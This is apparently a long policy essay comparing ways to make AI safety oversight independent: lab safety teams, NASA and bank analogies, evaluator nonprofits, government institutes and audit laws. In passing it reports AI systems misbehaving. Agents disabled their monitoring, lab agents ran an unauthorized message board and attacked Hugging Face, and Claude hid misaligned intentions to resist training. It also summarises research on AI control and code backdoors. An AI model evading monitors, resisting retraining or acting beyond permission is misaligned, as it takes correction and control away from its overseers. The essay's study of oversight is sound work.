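OpenAI has set up and closed more separate safety teams than any other lab. The best known was Superalignment, which it launched in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, and aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years.

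The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune soon reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it close to its promised share.

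Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team might have received less than the promise suggested. The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had later tripled, the promised amount would have been less than 7% of the new total. OpenAI also published no schedule for handing over the computing power, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was behind.

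The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how well prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready. He also wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI then reassigned the team's members. In September 2024, the company had also created the Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven members and was led by Joshua Achiam. OpenAI closed that team in February 2026 as part of what it called a routine reorganization, and made Achiam its chief futurist. The team mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, so closing it probably harmed safety research less than losing Superalignment did.

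Supporters of embedding can point out that each of the three OpenAI teams relied heavily on one or two prominent people, and that other teams could easily ignore the work it did. Advocates of separate divisions reply that none of the three had the protections these advocates call for. OpenAI's executives could close each team at any time, and none had its own fund or the right to delay a release. Superalignment had a famous leader and a public promise of resources, but it could not enforce that promise.

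This reply is convincing about money and computing power, because Leike complained about exactly the kind of dependence that a separate fund is meant to end. It is less convincing about job security. Sutskever, Leike and Brundage all resigned, so a rule against dismissal would not have kept them, though more resources or more freedom to publish might have.

The reply can also make the proposal almost impossible to refute, since an advocate can always say that a failed team had too little protection. Advocates could make it easier to test by specifying in advance how much protection should be enough and how long a protected team should survive. They also need to explain why a lab would agree. A chief executive willing to give a safety division this much independence might have listened to it anyway, while a reckless one would refuse. Labs seem most likely to adopt strong protections after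 a disaster or when a law requires them.

### NASA after the Columbia accident

NASA adopted similar protections after the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which NASA appointed, blamed the agency's organization as much as the foam. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA's safety offices had failed.

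Congress ordered NASA to create separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but their funding remained tied to the programs they were supposed to oversee. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission called for an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up an office within months but didn't give its head that authority, and other safety staff still depended on the programs for money. Government auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990 and suggested central funding. NASA had still not introduced it when the shuttle Columbia was lost.

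By then the shuttle program was buying safety services from NASA's regional centers, so it funded the jobs of the people who checked it. One manager at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the program, the center and headquarters, and was expected to assess his own activities independently. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff could either approve what the program's engineers had done or argue against people who almost always had more information. An AI lab could easily recreate these conditions by setting up a separate safety division and letting product teams decide how much of its work to pay for.

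The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers with its own power over safety requirements. According to the list of proposed powers published by Spaceflight Now, only the authority could grant waivers, which allow a shuttle to fly without meeting a technical standard. It would also independently verify that a shuttle was ready for launch and decide which events counted as anomalies. Managers had seen foam strike shuttles for 22 years and had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly.

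The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took its examples from organizations with excellent safety records. The US Navy's reactor program had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and its director served for at least eight years. The Aerospace Corporation independently checked launches for the Air Force and helped achieve a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are limited evidence because the board looked for successful organizations and the two groups of launches probably differed in other ways. The Aerospace Corporation was also a separate organization, so its record supports outside checking at least as much as it supports an internal division.

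The Navy's reactor program is also hard to place in this debate. It made the engineers who set technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than a separate office that inspected other people's work. Those engineers did not answer to the managers in charge of costs and schedules. A lab that copied this arrangement would put its safety staff in charge of the standards a model has to meet, including any exceptions, and leave all other decisions to product managers.

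NASA adopted much of the recommendation. In early 2005 it gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to experienced specialists. These specialists did not report to program managers, and programs did not control their funding. A task group reviewing NASA's progress judged that the agency had met the intent of the management recommendations, according to a status report carried by SpaceRef. NASA later replaced this system with one that ran through the heads of engineering at its centers, but kept technical authority separate from program management.

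The new system faced a serious test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both said that the shuttle Discovery was not ready to fly because foam might again come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. Griffin later defended the separation of technical and program management in a column for NASA's ASK Magazine, arguing that without it "one imperative or the other must dominate".

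The two officials could object openly, and everyone knew who had decided to go ahead. This was a great improvement on 2003, when the safety staff were mostly silent. But the two officials could not stop the launch, and a lab's safety division would be in the same position if the chief executive could overrule it. Even so, an executive might hesitate to overrule a named official on the record, especially if the board would hear about it.

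The shuttle's safety record after the Columbia accident is weak evidence of whether the reform worked. No crew died in the 22 flights between the accident and the shuttle's retirement in 2011, but NASA had lost only two shuttles in the first 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8%. If nothing had changed, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would still have been roughly two in three. NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so any real improvement would not be due to the technical authority alone.

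### Risk managers in American banks

Banks provide better statistics because there are many of them and they organize their risk management in different ways. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examined whether American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) had smaller extreme losses if their risk managers were strong and independent. The 72 companies in the study together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

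For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored the companies on six features. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether that person was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with finance experience and whether it met more often than average. They used a statistical technique to combine the six into a single index.

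The economists measured a company's extreme losses by its average share-price return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. The average loss on those days was 4.7%. Companies whose index was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large but not unusual difference, had extreme losses about 5% smaller the following year. When the economists compared each company with itself over time, the reduction was about 13%, which would bring an average loss of 4.7% down to about 4.1%.

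Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the financial crisis. Their extreme losses in 2007 and 2008 were about 11% smaller, and they had fewer bad loans and higher profits. An apparent link with smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities mostly disappeared after a fuller adjustment for company size. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against reading too much into the size of the crisis effects, because they come from comparing different companies, which may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

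A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and give its risk managers more power, in which case its caution, not the managers' power, would have reduced its losses. Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences in caution, but a company might still have become more cautious and made both changes at once. Further tests suggested to Ellul and Yerramilli that such changes could not explain the whole result. They also found that companies with unusually large losses in Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other companies did, so these banks, like NASA, seem not to have learned much from a bad experience.

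By 2008, all the companies still in the sample had a chief risk officer, compared with 40% in 1994, so having one cannot explain why some companies came through the crisis better than others. The officers differed more in rank and pay. Even in 2009, fewer than half were among their company's five best-paid executives.

This evidence supports having senior safety officials more than it supports the particular protections Caputo proposes. None of the six features covers who could dismiss the risk officer, whether the board had approved the appointment, or where the department's money came from. An officer could score highly even if the chief executive could dismiss them at will. The study also measures losses to shareholders, which bank executives have their own reasons to avoid. A dangerous AI model might mostly harm people with no connection to the lab, and the lab's executives would have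 less reason to listen to a warning about that. A lab that wanted to apply the bank results could start by making its head of safety an executive officer, paying that person as much as the head of research, and appointing directors who understand AI to a safety committee that meets often.

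## The case for independent nonprofits

Even a well-protected safety division belongs to the company it checks. An independent nonprofit has its own board, money and staff, so a company that dislikes its findings cannot fire the staff or cut the budget. It can also study several companies at once, which no company would let a competitor's employees do, and it works for the public instead of one company's owners.

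Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, bases his case for outside checks on what he saw there. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that nobody forced labs to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules". He pointed out that independent laboratories test vacuum cleaner batteries for fire risk. Brundage adds in *The Launch of AVERI* that people can agree with him without expecting a catastrophe, since whole industries also grew up to make electricity and the internet safer. These comparisons support outside testing, but a business could do that testing, so the case for nonprofits depends on what they can do that a paid inspector can't.

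### What a nonprofit can publish and compare

Redwood Research, the nonprofit that pioneered AI control, advises Google DeepMind, according to its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. Redwood has also publicly asked, in a post, whether Google DeepMind intentionally trains its models on their written reasoning, which many researchers fear could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In another post, Redwood criticized OpenAI for not being open about which cases of agents disabling their monitoring reach a human reviewer. Lab employees could raise either issue internally, but they would normally need their employer's permission to publish anything about it.

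Nonprofits can also study questions that labs have little commercial reason to fund. METR's *Why donate?* mentions a randomized trial in which experienced open-source programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Labs sell those tools, and the result was unlikely to help them do so.

A safety team at one lab can't easily tell whether a problem is specific to that lab. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR drew partly on incidents that companies had reported to it privately. METR concluded that agents inside the labs plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR also forecast that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially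 more plausible within months.

Less than two months after METR published its findings, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were communicating on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. This wasn't quite the event METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. METR had published a warning about a closely related danger, but it had no power to make OpenAI act on the warning.

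Nonprofits have sometimes had more influence by proposing general rules. METR prototyped a way for labs to strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and many labs have since adopted policies based on it. It probably helped that the proposal did not come from a competitor. METR's independence probably also helped with its best-known measurement, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR originally found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years, and in November 2026 it put the doubling time at less than four months. If a lab had published these figures, its rivals might have suspected it of choosing tasks that suited its own models.

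### How ARC Evals became METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit otherwise known for theoretical alignment work. The project gained attention by testing early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* later warned against making too much of those tests, and described them as informal pilots or research collaborations. The team had signed nondisclosure agreements, so it had no right to share its findings outside the labs. In GPT-4's case, it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never saw the version OpenAI released. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the release.

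A nonprofit that belonged to neither lab had therefore tested two of the most important models of the time with very little independence. The labs could not dismiss its staff because it was legally separate, but that separation did not give the staff a right to publish or to get more access.

ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC, and it became METR on 4 December. METR's *Updates* explain that the project was "wrapping up our incubation period" and becoming a standalone nonprofit. Nothing in the announcement suggests a quarrel. The separation also had practical advantages, because a standalone evaluator can raise money for evaluations alone and can adopt strict rules about lab money and secrets without imposing them on theorists who never deal with a lab.

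METR split off from ARC, a charity it had outgrown, so its history is weak evidence about whether an AI lab would let its own safety unit go. The lab would lose control over people who knew its secrets and might publish criticism of its products.

After the separation, METR needed money and access to models, and the money took some time to arrive. In October 2024 it announced its first institutional-scale funding, which came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its access also improved, from early versions of GPT-4 to the internal models of four labs.

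### METR's rules on money and secrets

METR does not accept donations from frontier lab employees, or gifts made "at the direction of" an employee, who might otherwise give through a foundation or a friend. Under an apparently earlier and looser rule, described by METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, it was open to donations from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. That rule would have allowed METR to rely on lab employees for 40% of its income. Lab employees often hold shares in their company, so METR would then have had good reason to worry about how they would react to a harsh report.

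The current wording does not mention former employees or outside investors, who may also own part of a lab. METR's main protection against them is having many donors, including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The British government's AI Security Institute also supports METR, which could become awkward if METR had to judge the institute's work.

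Donations can create bias too. People who fear an AI catastrophe may give more to a group that finds alarming things, so METR has some incentive to find them. The Frontier Risk Report is partly reassuring on this point because it also described what agents could not yet do. Still, an alarming report funded by worried donors calls for the same kind of scrutiny as a reassuring one funded by a lab.

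METR's general rule is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report. Disclosure lets readers judge a finding more carefully, but it does not remove the conflict.

Barnes also listed free access to the labs' models among METR's conflicting incentives. She wrote that several labs gave METR continuing access even when it was not evaluating anything for them.

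METR's confidentiality rules are much more detailed. As of February 2026, it sorted information into six levels, from public to restricted even within the organization. When a lab provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy also discourages staff from saying that METR does not have access to a model, because anyone who hears enough denials can work out by elimination which models it does have.

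These precautions help persuade labs to share their secrets with METR, a small charity that attackers have already targeted. In August 2026, METR disclosed that someone had stolen a key for accessing public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

But the rules also limit what METR's staff may say. They may comment on a lab only using public information, and under the policy they should avoid sweeping judgements except in official communication. An employee could say that a lab's safety policy lacks a particular component, but should not say that no lab is close to completing a certain task. Secrecy about a model's design is a reasonable condition of access, but it is less clear that the public benefits when some of the best-informed outsiders avoid giving general opinions about the labs.

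### Credits and permission

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how small its financial dependence on a lab can be. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. Compared with the $71 million of commitments, this is

$400,000 ÷ $71,000,000 ≈ 0.0056, or about 0.6%.

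The comparison is rough because donors may pay their commitments over several years and METR uses free credits for other work too. If the $71 million had to last three years, METR would have about $11.8 million for each half-year, and the credits for this investigation would equal 3.4% of that. Three investigations of the same size in six months would equal about 10%. METR could still pay these costs itself, but it would have to give up other projects.

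METR could not buy the evidence, because the investigators worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought, all of which belonged to OpenAI. METR would have had a large bill if OpenAI had refused the credits, but it could not have investigated at all without the company's permission.

Suppose a harsh paragraph about a lab raises the chance that the lab will refuse the next investigation from 10% to 30%. On average, the nonprofit loses a fifth of an investigation, whether it has $7 million or $71 million in the bank. More donations do not reduce this loss, so a rule against taking money from labs leaves much of the problem unsolved.

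METR's investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement while they were drafting and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Such admissions are unusual, and this one is better evidence of the effect than anything a critic could infer from the terms of the agreement.

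In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could respond to unwelcome findings by ending METR's free credits or not inviting it back. Another found the investigation limited but much better than having only OpenAI's own account. Both can be right, because METR's staff were free to disagree with OpenAI in a way that OpenAI's employees were not, but METR still risked losing the credits and future invitations.

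A nonprofit that works with several labs is less dependent on any one of them. If one of the four labs in the Frontier Risk Report had refused to take part, METR could have studied the other three, and readers would have noticed which was missing. Working with several labs helps less when only one lab has the evidence, as in an incident investigation, or when all the labs object to the same kind of finding.

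### Selling evaluations or giving them away

METR does not charge AI labs for its assessments, but some outside evaluators do charge for their work, and others leave auditing to other organizations.

| Organization | Legal form | Main sources of money | What it offers labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations | Assessments, without payment |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Philanthropic grants | Advice and joint research |
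| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | Nonprofit | Donations | Proposed standards and pilot audits |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Mostly philanthropy | Consulting, normally at market rates |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Investors, customers and some philanthropy | Paid evaluations and monitoring tools |

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, charges labs because it does not want charitable donations to subsidize private companies. Donors might reasonably object to paying for product tests for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. According to *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its revenue, so losing all of them at once would hurt FAR.AI but not force it to close. FAR.AI says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. However, it does sign nondisclosure agreements and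 often cannot discuss its tests of unreleased models, so the revenue cap does little to help readers learn what those tests found.

Apollo Research also charges for evaluations. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price, never lets its pay depend on the result, and accepts no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. These rules stop a lab from paying for a particular answer, but an evaluator may still hope for repeat business from a satisfied lab.

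In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic also uses. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The new company raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a separate team to sell safety products, beginning with tools for monitoring AI agents. It reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. When the board grows to six, two seats will be reserved for mission directors. They will still hold only a third of the seats, so they could not win an ordinary majority vote alone.

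Selling monitoring tools gives Apollo a conflict of interest that METR avoids. If a lab bought Apollo's monitor and the monitor missed harm caused by one of the lab's agents, Apollo would have to review its own product when evaluating the lab's safeguards. Apollo could refuse to evaluate labs that use its tools, but the labs that most need evaluating might be some of its best customers. Still, a business can grow without persuading a foundation to fund each new project, and a working monitor may prevent more harm than a report that nobody acts on.

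AVERI, which Brundage co-founded, studies how AI auditing should work and advocates for it, but does not sell audits. It plans some pilot audits but expects existing audit firms or new companies to do most of the auditing. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, and no donor provided a majority. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI systems and could benefit from better audits. AVERI also accepts gifts from current and former non-executive employees of AI labs, whereas METR would refuse gifts from current employees. Brundage said that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Such gifts are less worrying for a think tank than for an evaluator, but they will become more worrying if AVERI starts auditing the labs where its donors work.

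Redwood is harder to classify. By July 2022 it had received more than $9.4 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so it did not need labs as customers to get started, but it has since worked closely with them. With Anthropic, it showed that Claude sometimes hid misaligned intentions to resist attempts to train it. Collaboration can therefore produce findings that reflect badly on the lab, though this is only one project, and a lab can choose which projects to join.

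A strict ban on funding from AI labs therefore seems most useful for an organization that publishes judgements about particular labs. It matters less for one that develops research methods, because other researchers can test a method without trusting its inventors.

### Salaries, friendships and job changes

An evaluator needs staff who understand frontier models, and labs can pay these people far more. Barnes wrote that the labs' safety arguments were becoming more complex and increasingly depended on details of training, so METR had to hire people who might otherwise work at a lab. Rapidly rising pay at AI companies made this harder. Kahn notes that labs often lure away people with the mix of skills an auditor needs, so a company can weaken its auditor by offering the auditor's staff good jobs.

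Brundage proposes assembling teams. A financial auditor, a specialist in breaking into computer systems, a researcher from a safety nonprofit and an academic might together have skills that few individuals have. This would let more people take part, but someone on the team would still have to know how labs train models.

Funding also helps nonprofits hire. AVERI's target of $13 million would cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year including all other costs. At the same rate, METR's $71 million would pay for about 50 people for three years. METR credits donors with helping it hire researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. A nonprofit still cannot offer shares that might multiply in value, and it now has to compete with consulting firms such as Accenture, which plans to spend about 14 times as much on its work with Anthropic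 as METR raised.

People also move between labs and evaluators. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions hiring the economist Tom Cunningham, whose previous job was at OpenAI. Moves from evaluators to labs are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes to work at a lab may avoid offending it. A nonprofit could forbid its staff from joining a lab they had recently assessed, but that would make recruitment even harder, and some of the best candidates would go straight to the lab.

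Personal ties are harder to regulate than jobs. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC, whose evaluations project tested Claude. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive. This does not show that anyone softened a result, but readers of the test results would want to know about the connection.

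Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organizations and communities that benefit from its grants, and says these ties can give staff useful knowledge as well as create conflicts. In a field this small, a funder that avoided everyone its staff knew might have few competent people left to fund. It is more practical to keep people with close ties out of the decision and tell readers about any ties that remain. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its current supporters, so this tie is less relevant to METR's recent work.

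Nonprofits also share staff. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked under contract to METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and METR lists him among its technical staff. Agreement between Redwood and METR should therefore count for less than two independent confirmations.

### Keeping up with unreleased models

Outside researchers often study models that labs have already released, while the labs work on newer ones. Testing each model just before release reduces this lag but does not eliminate it. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended to release as a product. A nonprofit that tested only models awaiting release might never have examined that model. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of finished models could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development.

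Some research does not need the newest model. In its early work on AI control, Redwood used GPT-4 to stand in for a model that might be deceiving its developers, and tested methods for catching backdoors, or hidden weaknesses, in the code GPT-4 wrote. The tests needed to show whether the methods worked against an opponent trying to defeat them. Labs that use these methods did not have to invent them, though they still have to repeat the tests with stronger models.

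METR now favours judging current danger by assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of one model at a time. These assessments can include research models and employees' internal use of agents, whether or not the company is about to release anything. They can still miss a model that the company trains and uses between assessments, which matters because agents can do a lot in a few months.

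Evaluators who work inside a lab for longer should miss less. In November 2026 Apollo Research described a pilot in which six evaluators would spend four months at OpenAI, covering training, testing and internal use. They should see problems at about the same time as OpenAI's own staff. But they depend more on the lab than an outsider who buys access to a released model does, and if OpenAI chose not to renew the arrangement, Apollo would lose access to the models it most wanted to study.

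## The case for public institutes and legally required access

A government institute that relies on the labs' consent can lose access just as a nonprofit can. The British AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, but had no power to demand access when the company withheld a newer model that September. Advocates of legally required access conclude that evaluators need a legal right to test models, because otherwise the companies decide when they are evaluated.

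Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined other organizations in calling for mandatory, independent audits in a September letter to US Senate leaders. They called the labs' recent promises of openness a step forward, but wrote that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". FAR.AI, which also signed the letter, charges labs for its work and might gain customers from such a law.

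Even a few refusals can keep the most dangerous models from being tested, because the lab chooses which models to withhold. Suppose a lab finishes ten models in a year, two of them dangerous, and lets an institute test eight. If the lab picked the eight at random, the institute would test 1.6 dangerous models on average. If it held back the two that worried it most, the institute might test neither of the dangerous ones. A lab may also refuse for innocent reasons, such as a lack of time, and outsiders usually can't tell why it refused.

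The best argument for keeping access voluntary is that labs may share more with a partner than with an inspector. The AI Security Institute wrote that its evaluations were better because Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A lab compelled by law might hand over only what the statute listed and have a lawyer answer questions. It could still offer more than the legal minimum, but it would have less reason to if a bad result could lead to a fine or a ban.

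### The British and American institutes

The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers control its budget and can change its tasks. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a law that would make the labs' testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. In 2026 the institute was still part of the department, then led by Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and still tested models by agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

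The British government also wants other things from the labs. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, Google DeepMind will work more closely with the institute and share more technical information. The same document gives British scientists priority access to the company's research tools, including AlphaGenome and the weather model WeatherNext. A minister who wants to keep that access has a reason to avoid a quarrel over one model's test results, and the institute's scientists work for the minister, though they may not care about the tools themselves.

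Labs have also begun to pay for some of the institute's activities. OpenAI and Microsoft support its Alignment Project, which gives researchers grants, computing power and advice (Computer Weekly, *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*). OpenAI's contribution is about £5.6 million out of £27 million, or 21% (Capacity, *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*, 2026). METR would refuse such a gift. The conflict of interest is milder here because the money pays for research on methods, not tests of OpenAI's models. Still, an institute that hopes for a second contribution has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

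The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Department of Commerce. CAISI depends on Congress for money, and in 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million, far less than the British institute receives. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

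Government testers have some advantages that few charities could match. CAISI often receives versions of developers' models with weaker safeguards or none, so its staff can measure what the models can do when they don't refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. An evaluator may need secret government information to judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon is correct.

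But the public can't read the results of classified tests. Neither institute is legally required to publish its findings, and both hold back trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. In late 2024 they jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and called the results preliminary. When NIST announced the 2026 agreements, it mentioned voluntary product improvements and a clearer understanding within government, but not public reports.

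In September 2025, CAISI published one of its harshest reports, on the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test them and risked no future access by criticizing them. It has more to lose by publishing a similar report about an American lab. An unpublished finding can still help if the lab fixes the problem, as labs have sometimes done after such tests, but if the lab ignores it, the public may never know.

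### New names and new instructions in 2025

Both institutes lost the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes, not on bias or freedom of speech. The government announced a cooperation agreement with Anthropic the same day.

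The American institute changed more. President Biden's administration created it in 2023. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the institute's director left within weeks. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also gave it new tasks, including assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules. CAISI therefore has to both judge American labs and defend their interests abroad.

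Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had renegotiated its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan. If a statute had fixed the terms of testing, a new secretary could not have changed them without Congress.

The changes seem to have done less damage than their critics feared. Both institutes kept testing for the most dangerous capabilities, and the British one still funds alignment research. By May 2026 the White House was considering stricter oversight of new models. The strongest reason for concern is that no legislature voted on either change, and a future minister could narrow an institute's work much further just by making another announcement.

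In the United States, a House proposal called the Great American AI Act would stop a commerce secretary from redesigning CAISI alone. LawAI, a legal research group, says the bill would write CAISI into law, move it out of NIST and authorize $100 million a year, ten times the 2024 amount. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would also let CAISI pay some technical experts more than the usual government limits. Congress could still cut the budget, and a president could still appoint a director who didn't want to find problems.

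### What the rules require and what Congress might add

| Rule or proposal | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What happens if a lab refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The lab | The lab | No penalty |
| EU code of practice | The lab | Normally the lab | It must comply with the AI Act in another way; the EU can test the model itself and impose fines |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The lab | The lab | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
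| SAFE AI Act draft | The US government | Probably taxpayers | Civil penalties; the government could block the model |

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to hire an external safety auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The accord may produce outside audits a year before any American law does. However, it is nonbinding (*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, Political Wire, 2026), so a company that missed a deadline would risk only embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

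The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests.

Under the code, a company can skip the outside test if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company began looking early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable because qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company that offered evaluators too little time or access could end up using it often.

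Beyond the code, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public may learn little from this process, because companies make their disclosures under the AI Act privately to a government agency, as the California State Senate pointed out when promoting the state's own law.

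Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. These conditions alone do not stop a lab from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

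The access provisions are stronger. A lab must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Unlike METR, an auditor in Illinois would not have to bargain for this material.

But the auditor's task is narrow. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The developer writes its own legally required safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework might pass easily. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) raised a similar objection to California's law, under which a company can drop a safety commitment by publishing a new policy. Audits are good at catching a lab that breaks its commitments, but they are much less useful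 when the lab withdraws those commitments first.

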